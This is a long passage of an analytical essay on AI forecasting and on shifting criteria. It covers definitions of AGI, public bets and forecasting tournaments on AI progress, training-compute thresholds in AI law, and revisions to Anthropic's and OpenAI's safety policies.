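The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than all of these. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could do nearly any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence, and Shane Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made it popular in the following decade. In 2007 Legg and his supervisor Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without setting a human level it had to reach. By 2023 Legg had set one, typical human performance. A DeepMind paper he co-wrote that autumn called ChatGPT "emerging" AGI and reserved "competent" AGI for systems that match at least the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. That is a higher standard than typical human performance,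 but no system had met either, so the change did not disqualify any system that had already passed.

Marcus gives his own definition of general intelligence in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* and dates it to May 2023. That date is probably a year late. The definition appeared in an open letter to Elon Musk at the end of May 2022, and in his 2023 reply to Legg, Marcus dated it to eighteen months earlier. The error works against him, because the earlier date puts his definition before ChatGPT.

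He also says that Legg and Goertzel approved it. But "comparable to human intelligence" doesn't specify which humans, and Legg and Marcus later argued over that.

Marcus accuses OpenAI of "mission creep" since February 2023, when the company described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". He lists the charter's economic wording as an example, but OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, so that wording cannot be a retreat from the 2023 description. He makes a better objection to the wording itself, which is that a company could replace every job with a separate specialized program and none of those programs would be general.

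The profit definition comes from a December 2024 report in The Information. It mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Marcus replied that on this definition the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. He is right that profit does not measure intelligence, but two companies writing a contract have a reason to want a figure an auditor can check. The definition becomes a problem if an executive presents meeting it to the public as a scientific result.

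OpenAI had therefore used three definitions within seven years, and it never said which one it would use to announce AGI. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", without saying which definition he meant. This doesn't count as moving the goalposts, because nobody can tell what the original criterion was. A reader who applies the five questions can't get past the one about whether OpenAI had a criterion.

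Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both at Google, lowered the standard for AGI most openly. In October 2023 they argued in the magazine Noema that AGI was already here, because the best language models could discuss any topic, do many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn from instructions. They thought later generations would see these models as the first real examples of AGI despite their flaws. Marcus calls this an attempt to "retrofit" the definition to whatever AI systems happened to do, and he offers two counterexamples. The models could not reliably write a biography without making things up, which is a fair objection because people can. They also could not play grandmaster-level chess without illegal moves. Requiring legal moves is reasonable, but requiring grandmaster strength is not, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed competence and hardly any human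 plays at that level.

Much of the lowering of the standard for AGI went unannounced. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI at first meant a computer that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most people in the field dropped the physical tasks, and some later dropped everything without economic value. No single person made all these changes, so nobody is to blame for them, but a company that announces AGI today would be claiming much less than the term first meant. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told the magazine that "we don't know what we want".

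The claim that AGI had arrived came back in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Spanish newspaper Expansión put it in a headline. Marcus disputed it, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. This fits François Chollet's rule, which a system cannot satisfy by finishing one set of games. But ARC Prize is partly to blame for the confusion, because it put "AGI" in the name of a test that a system can pass without being AGI. The computer scientist Ben Recht had already complained to Science News that there is "nothing about ARC that's general".

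### What a bet fixes

A definition is much harder to adjust once money depends on it. Before the result is known, a good bet fixes the *criterion* (what has to happen), the *date* (the deadline), the *judge* (who decides unclear cases) and the *stake* (what the loser gives up).

Without a judge, people can disagree about whether a plain forecast came true. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected and marked forecasts about that year. One was from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who claimed that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked it "false in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric. That may well be the sensible reading, but Amodei had not specified a metric, and Taylor chose one afterwards.

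The stakes also indicate how likely a bettor thinks a win is. Someone who risks $20 to win $10 makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 20 / (20 + 10), or two thirds. In general, a person who stakes *a* to win *b* should believe the chance is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*), if they care about the money.

The programmer Victor Taelin's forecast shows how much the definition of AGI matters. He said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Taylor marks this false. Within another year AI had produced the Riemann proof, so someone's system has very likely passed Taelin's test since. Few people would call a system AGI just because it can prove theorems, so his test was clear but narrower than the usual meaning of the term.

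### Marcus's offers to Musk

In May 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that there would not be, and others soon raised the pot to $500,000. Marcus and Ernest Davis chose five tasks, and Musk would win if machines could do any three in 2029. The tasks were to follow a film and explain the characters' motives, do the same with a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

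Musk did not take the bet. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million against that, with a harder list that included Nobel-caliber discoveries, and Musk did not accept that either. Taylor marks Musk's 2024 forecast mostly false and records a later one, that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and otherwise would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Unlike Musk, Marcus had named conditions under which he would admit to being wrong. Refusing a bet proves nothing about a person's sincerity, though, and $1 million is a small sum to Musk.

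### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, did accept. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage published the terms of a bet that runs to the end of 2027, with tasks taken from both of Marcus's earlier lists. They left out physical jobs such as cooking so that the result would not depend on robotics. The ten tasks are:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about characters and motives.
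2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
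6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert, without merely gluing existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same condition.
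10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify.

If AI can do eight of these, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should think his chance of winning is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. According to the terms, readers should not infer Marcus's confidence from them. Each man also pledged to donate his sum whoever wins, so the loser mainly loses the choice of charity and some reputation.

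A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, decides what is feasible and may take months to do so. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, as long as a system could do it with about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate programs for the ten tasks would not qualify, though some tailoring is allowed. The panel has broad discretion, so there could still be disagreement in 2028 about what was feasible in 2027.

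Both men agreed that if AI could do eight of the ten tasks, that would be strong evidence that it had become general, but they did not agree that fewer would show it had not. Six of the tasks are ones that ordinary adults or experts can do, and four are at the limit of what the most able people can do, so Brundage needs AI to do at least two of the hardest four. No human being could do eight of the ten. Brundage would lose the bet if AI matched a competent professional on the other six tasks but could do none of the hardest four.

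Marcus claims that his goalposts have not moved, and this is true of his definition of AGI. But the test he attaches to it has become harder. In 2022, an AI needed to pass three tasks out of five. In 2024, he and Brundage settled on eight out of ten, with a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel among the tasks. This doesn't count as moving a goalpost, because he made the change in public, with his opponent's consent, and before any system had passed the easier version. Still, when he says AGI is not here, people will probably ask which list he means, particularly if an AI passes the 2022 one.

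The terms have since changed slightly. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task and discussed them with Davis. The task then became converting 20 papers out of 20, limited to proofs that build on mathematics already in computer libraries or close to what they contain. The change makes the task easier for a machine and came long before the deadline.

Marcus had predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor judged him correct, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Since then, results in mathematics have made the proof task look well within reach, and perhaps the discovery task too, though the judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery and whether Levent Alpöge's steering amounted to more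 than "little or no human involvement". Astra's results on games without instructions are relevant to the video game task, although those games are far smaller than most commercial ones. The bet has about a year left to run.

If the panel grants Brundage both proofs and discoveries, he can win without a prize-worthy book or screenplay, but he would need all six of the easier tasks. The outcome would then depend on whether the obituaries, briefs and code are reliably free of errors. Marcus has complained about this kind of unreliability since GPT-2.

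Brundage also made a riskier forecast in 2025. Asked when AI would have dangerous capabilities that could cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds dead, he answered that it seemed to be that year. Taylor marks this "likely false". Brundage predicted a capability, not an incident, so a year without such an incident does not refute him. But he takes AI risk seriously and gave his warning a specific date, and the evidence for it has not appeared, which makes it a better example for critics than the letters of 2023.

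### An economist's exam

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm at the start of 2023 and graded it a D. Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, a few hundred dollars that no AI would earn an A on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

About two months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A. Caplan worried that the answers might have leaked into its training text, so he gave it a newer exam, and it got an A on that too. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades," he wrote. "GPT-4 is the wolf." He said he now expected to lose the bet.

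Caplan graded the exam in his own bet, which would normally be a flaw, but here it makes the result more convincing because he graded against his own interest. He stated a criterion, checked the obvious excuse for dismissing the result and changed his mind almost six years before the deadline. He conceded only that AI would be able to pass his exams, and Barnett does not infer an economic upheaval from this either. Taylor's collection includes Barnett's forecast that American economic growth will not exceed 15% in any year up to 2029.

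### A raven with a key in its mouth

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet $100 against a commenter called Vitor, who doubted that larger AI models would learn to put the parts of a scene together correctly in pictures. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which skeptics find a task that an AI fails, a bigger AI solves it, and the skeptics pick a slightly less trivial task that supposedly requires true intelligence.

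They chose five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. An image program would produce ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would decide any dispute.

That September Alexander declared victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that several of the pictures got details wrong and that the prompts used robots in place of people, because the version of Imagen he used did not generate people. He withdrew the claim. In July 2025, after OpenAI had added a much better image generator to ChatGPT, he announced a win again, and this time the pictures matched the prompts.

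In the first announcement, an optimist loosened a criterion after seeing a result he liked. He had written "every particular", but he accepted robots in place of people and counted near misses as hits. He corrected himself in public, which was possible only because his readers could quote the original terms back to him.

He eventually won, and the forecast was a good one. But the post's full title is *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, and the result is weaker support for size as the cause. The bet's terms covered only what a machine would be able to draw, not why. The 2025 generator was built into a language model and worked differently from the programs of 2022, and it also had three more years of work behind it.

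### One bit for Yudkowsky

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worry about AI takeover, were arguing over whether progress would come in jumps or along fairly smooth curves. They looked for a question on which their odds differed and found one in whether an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%, and Christiano at 8%.

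They staked credibility instead of money. In early 2022, Christiano worked out how strongly the result should count as evidence. Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold at least twice the probability Christiano had, a ratio that statisticians call one bit of evidence. If AI won gold, someone who had started out undecided between them should then give Yudkowsky's view a two-thirds probability. If AI failed, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and the same person's confidence in Christiano's view should rise only from 50% to about 52%.

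The models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky gets his bit. Both men had thought a gold unlikely. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest in those years. That is normally the sixth problem, which the 2025 models failed to solve.

The medal is much better evidence that progress was fast than that it was sudden. A Google DeepMind system had already reached silver-medal level in 2024, which looks more like a steep curve than a jump. Even when two people agree on a question and record their odds, the result may be only weak evidence about the theories behind those odds. Christiano pointed out that it would take many more questions of this kind to learn much.

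### A tournament on the end of the world

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts on particular risks took part, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They gave forecasts, tried to persuade one another and forecast again. The median forecast of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki, and the debate barely narrowed the gap.

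Critics of risk advocates like to quote the lower figure, because superforecasters have earned some trust. As short-term questions resolved, it became easier to judge whether they deserve that trust on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

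On AI, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The institute drew those averages from four questions, three about benchmarks and one about the olympiad. For an olympiad gold by 2025, the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The experts' figure is very close to Christiano's.

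The more worried group did better on AI, but still not well. A forecaster who gave an average probability of 25% to the outcomes that occurred was surprised, though less than one who gave 10%. The sample is also tiny, with only four questions, and they are related, so one unexpected improvement in the models would have affected all of them.

The 38 resolved questions were among 172 in the tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the organizers also looked for a link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, and found no clear one. The forecasters who scored best were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

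Critics therefore cannot cite the scores to claim that the best forecasters are the least worried about AI. Risk advocates also cannot cite them as proof that people who foresaw AI progress are right about extinction, because forecasting how fast a benchmark score rises is a different skill from judging what a superintelligence would do. At most, the tournament is a reason to give less weight to low estimates of extinction risk that assume AI will advance slowly.

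Another experiment also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. The forecasters he hired in 2021 expected the best model a year later to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored about 50%. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. The public forecasts on Metaculus and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated.

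Taylor found the opposite error in volunteered forecasts about 2025, most of which overestimated AI. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and another expected an AI agent to replace half of white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor attributes some of this to selection, since people who expect little from AI seldom publish predictions about the next year. Panels recruited to answer a fixed list of questions have tended to underestimate AI, while people who choose their own questions have tended to overestimate it, so whether forecasters appear too high or too low depends on which group is counted.

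### Scoring 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus

If bets are rare and tournaments cover only their own questions, another way to check a person's record is to go through everything they have published. Someone posting as davegoldblatt did this for Marcus in March 2026. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports that the project extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and compared them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The data are in a public GitHub repository, marcus-claims-dataset.

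The main conclusion is that Marcus is more right than wrong where the evidence can be checked, and does best when he is specific and technical. In a discussion on frontpage, a copy of the forum Hacker News, davegoldblatt gave some results by theme. Of 120 claims about hallucination, 57% were rated supported, and of 63 claims about an AI bubble, 41% were rated contradicted. Warnings about security flaws did well. Claims that deep learning is hitting a wall did worst, and Marcus repeated them more often as the evidence against them accumulated.

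If the scores are right, that pattern matters more than the overall rate. The accurate claims mostly describe flaws in the models of the time, while the claim that did worst is a forecast about whether the method could improve. Someone's being right that a 2023 chatbot invents court cases is a poor reason to trust their view of what a 2026 model will do.

But language models did the scoring, and no human verified the verdicts. Claude judged all 2,218 claims from its own general knowledge and stored no reasons or sources. ChatGPT separately assessed 164 themes using documents published by the AI companies. When a reader on the forum asked why the dataset counts a statement about Tesla as supported, davegoldblatt conceded that the only answer was "Claude said so". He agreed with the critic that the dataset was "a structured first draft" and not a final verdict. It is also circular to have Anthropic's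 and OpenAI's products grade a man who has spent years criticizing them, although they gave him fairly favorable grades.

The verdict on a claim often depends on which model gives it. Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims that all five scored. On 23% of the 997, the most distant verdicts were at least two points apart, so most disagreements were between neighboring verdicts, such as "true" and "mostly true". Jordanova's work is connected with the platform that supplied the claims. Even so, a single model's verdict on a single claim is unreliable, and an average over hundreds of claims is more reliable only if the errors are not all in the same direction.

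The selection of claims would be a problem even with perfect judges. Another reader pointed out that many of the "supported" claims are trivial or matters of opinion, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Each of these raises Marcus's score as much as a risky forecast that came true. Another commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true premise earns less credit when Marcus uses it to reach a false conclusion.

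How the bubble claims score also depends on when they are scored. As of March 2026, there had been no crash. On 5 November, Marcus (2026) announced that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the fall in the markets at $2.5 trillion. If the fall lasts, some claims that the dataset marks as contradicted will look early instead of wrong. Marcus would deserve credit for any that gave a roughly correct date, and much less for those that said only that a crash was coming.

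People who disagree about Marcus could easily improve on the dataset. They could draw 100 claims at random, discard the opinions and the claims nobody disputed when he made them, and have one admirer and one critic score the rest separately, with a source for each verdict. The verdicts they agreed on would be more useful than all 2,218 scores. The same method would work for Yudkowsky, Altman or Musk.

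## Legal and voluntary thresholds that were raised, lowered or dropped

Checking whether Marcus or Musk moved a goalpost means searching years of posts. Thresholds are easier to check because they are written into rules, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. Some thresholds in AI policy are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Others, mostly in companies' own policies, describe a model ability that calls for extra protection.

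### Lines drawn in operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each step up in the exponent multiplies that number by ten, so 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

| Rule or proposal | Line | Consequence of crossing it | What became of it |
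| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Future Society (2023) | 10^23 | Outside audits, tight security, withdrawal of models not shown to be trustworthy | Still only a proposal |
| US executive order on AI (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (in force August 2024) | 10^25 | Evaluations, adversarial tests, incident reports, cybersecurity | Number unchanged |
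| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, audits, liability | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on the model's parameters | The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Incident reports, and a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
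| Draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2025) | 10^24, with monitoring from 10^22 | A ban | Still only a proposal |

Governments have dropped thresholds, but none in the table has raised or lowered one. Trump's repeal of the executive order was a change of policy under a new president, so it doesn't count as moving the goalposts. His party had promised the repeal before he took office, and he did not claim that any result had discredited the 10^26 threshold.

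California's SB 53 uses the same training-compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but places lighter duties on developers. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 a year later. His objection applies to both bills, but it matters less for SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

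### How many models have crossed

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, according to OpenAI, so it had exceeded The Future Society's threshold three years before the group proposed it. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which put the EU's threshold just below the training compute of the best model of the time. It estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5.

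The 10^26 threshold was above every model publicly known in October 2023. Only two of the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure exceed it, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 and 22 more that it could not rule out. The list runs only to the middle of 2025 and counts variants of one base model once. Many entries are informed guesses. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it just under 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model known to have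 reached that level.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research institute GovAI, forecasts that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will rise to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

### Should the number go up or down?

The EU's problem is that it has not updated its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model above the threshold is only presumed to be among them. The European Commission describes the figure as an initial value that it may update so that the rule continues to single out those models. According to an analysis in *AI Act Documents*, 10^25 may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, and people drafting the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk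 duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

The law's criterion is that a model be among the most advanced, so the Commission could now raise the number to 10^26 without abandoning that criterion, though critics might call it a retreat. Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out, so its cut-off rises automatically. That definition would be awkward in a law, because a company could not be sure of its duties until it knew what its competitors had trained.

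Someone who worries about a fixed level of ability has the opposite problem, because a cap meant to keep that ability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve. If researchers need a third as much compute each year for the same result, which is roughly the recent rate, then a model as good as GPT-4, trained in 2022, would need 2.1 × 10^25 / 3^4 operations in 2026, or about 2.6 × 10^23. That is less than GPT-3 took. Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME asked for a ceiling on training compute that would move down in this way. If his institute lowers its 10^24 threshold next year, the change will be consistent with that proposal.

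Raising or lowering a threshold can be fair, and legislators have to know whether the rule is meant to follow the leading models or to mark a danger.

### False alarm or cheap trigger

Critics can make a strong case that these thresholds were false alarms. Dozens of models have crossed 10^25 operations, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to any of them, yet the EU presumes that they all pose "systemic risk." Epoch AI lists Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25, so it falls under the same presumption as Grok-3, which took about 40 times as much compute. If officials attach an alarming label to that many harmless products, people will stop taking it seriously.

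Defenders reply that the threshold is a way to choose which models to examine, not a prediction that they are dangerous, so a model that crosses it and proves harmless is not a false alarm. A company whose model passes 10^25 must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, test the model against attackers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The biggest developers would do much of this anyway.

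This defense is sound if the threshold only triggers scrutiny and its drafters said so at the time. The US executive order asked only for reports, and the EU's text only presumes that a model belongs in the category and lets the company argue otherwise. The defense works less well for The Future Society, which justified its threshold by existential risk and was prepared to have models withdrawn. It doesn't work at all for the draft treaty, because a ban on everything above 10^24 goes beyond scrutiny and depends on the claim that training at that scale is too dangerous to allow. The institute can say that it fears what somebody might build next with that much compute, not GPT-4 itself. But a legislator should then ask for evidence for that fear, since the ban would have made every model on Epoch AI's list illegal.

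A threshold can also be a poor trigger without being a false prediction. DeepSeek's V3, the base of its reasoning model R1, took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below the EU's threshold, yet R1 came close to o1 on many tests. Epoch AI cannot estimate the training compute of o1 and o3 from their scores, because both models also use a lot of compute while answering. Newsom's worry about smaller models was reasonable, and the EU partly allows for it by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

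### If-then commitments

Compute is easy to count but only loosely connected with danger. Company policies set thresholds by what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger but harder to measure. In 2023 Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place, and if we don't have them in time, we will wait".

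An if-then commitment is an attempt to fix a criterion before the result is known. It resembles a campsite owner's promise, made in dry weather, to clear the site if the river reaches a mark she has painted on a post. She has no reason to cheat when she makes the promise, so it settles an argument she would otherwise have in the rain, with a full site and money to lose. The promise can fail if nobody can read the mark, if she repaints it higher, or if she finds that she can't afford to clear the site while the campsite next door stays open.

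Anthropic's version used AI Safety Levels. In 2023 the company wrote that these levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The first problems were small ones, which Anthropic (2026) admitted in its policy's public version log in October 2024. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy asked for. Anthropic said that none of this posed more than minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushing tests, which Anthropic said makes them worse.

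A change in May 2025 is the nearest thing to a moved goalpost in the policy's history. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and disclosed this in its change log as a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. Anthropic had therefore loosened its own criterion just before it had to meet it. It may be unreasonable to expect a company to stop a determined expert on its own staff, but that was equally true when Anthropic wrote the standard.

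### Dropping the pause

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a much bigger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Some of the demanding protections became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and it added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals.

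Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety commitments. Its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. By the time a laboratory trial had finished, there were stronger models. Government action on AI safety had also been slow, especially at the federal level in the United States, though Anthropic counted as a success that California, New York and the EU had started to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for a model's parameters as "currently not possible". An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI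 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky wrote one of the best-known defenses of if-then commitments in 2024. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took much of the responsibility for the change, which he had been pushing for about a year. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed revision and had specifically mentioned the case in which other developers made no similar commitments. He also conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

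A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of his post disagreed. The critic said Anthropic employees had told him that they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting one. He argued that if the commitment had been conditional, the policy could have said so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless.

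On the five questions, Anthropic had stated the criterion, changed it itself, and admitted and explained the change. The result was not quite settled when it made the change. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but had added that crossing it was getting hard to rule out with confidence. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. It kept its conclusion that it could responsibly go on building leading models.

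That makes it more a withdrawn promise than a moved goalpost, and the critics' complaint is really about the promise. People rely on a promise in a way they don't rely on a criterion, which only specifies what would count as evidence, and some joined Anthropic or defended it because of this promise. Competition was foreseeable in 2023 and would have been just as good a reason then. It is therefore an honest reason for the new policy, but Anthropic should have stated the condition plainly in the old one.

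### OpenAI removes a category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, tracked four dangers: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from Low to Critical and could release a model only if every grade was Medium or below after safeguards. The second version, in April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, for instance by restricting political campaigning.

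OpenAI dropped the persuasion category before any model had failed it. It had graded GPT-4o and o1 Medium, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. It also announced and explained the decision, so it did not move a goalpost by the definition used here. After the change, however, a persuasion test could no longer stop a launch, and someone who thought persuasion a serious danger in 2023 had no new evidence against that view.

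The same version added an exception for competitors. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the other company. Anthropic's critics had asked for that kind of plain statement. But with this exception, the commitment is strong only while even the least careful competitor behaves well, which is when it is least needed.

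### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a whole, not in researchers' productivity. This is harder to meet, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. A suspicious reader could see the clarification as a way for Anthropic to avoid meeting the threshold.

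The *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, the threshold in its policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. With an estimate this close to the threshold, Anthropic's point about ambiguity is hard to dispute.

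On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy reasonably allows this, because the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time benchmarks show it, but outsiders can't check the company's expectations. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the models, the amount of acceleration or the date, and that Anthropic had redacted forecasts from METR's assessment. He found no separate announcement on the company's policy page.

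Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause if a threshold was met without the matching safeguards, but under the new policy the company said that it was evaluating the implications. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped the company fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic also raised the standards it must meet before training and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but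 wants to slow it down.

The delay is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would never give up anything commercially important without a binding commitment. It does not show that the commitment was unnecessary, because without one Anthropic could still choose not to slow down in the future.

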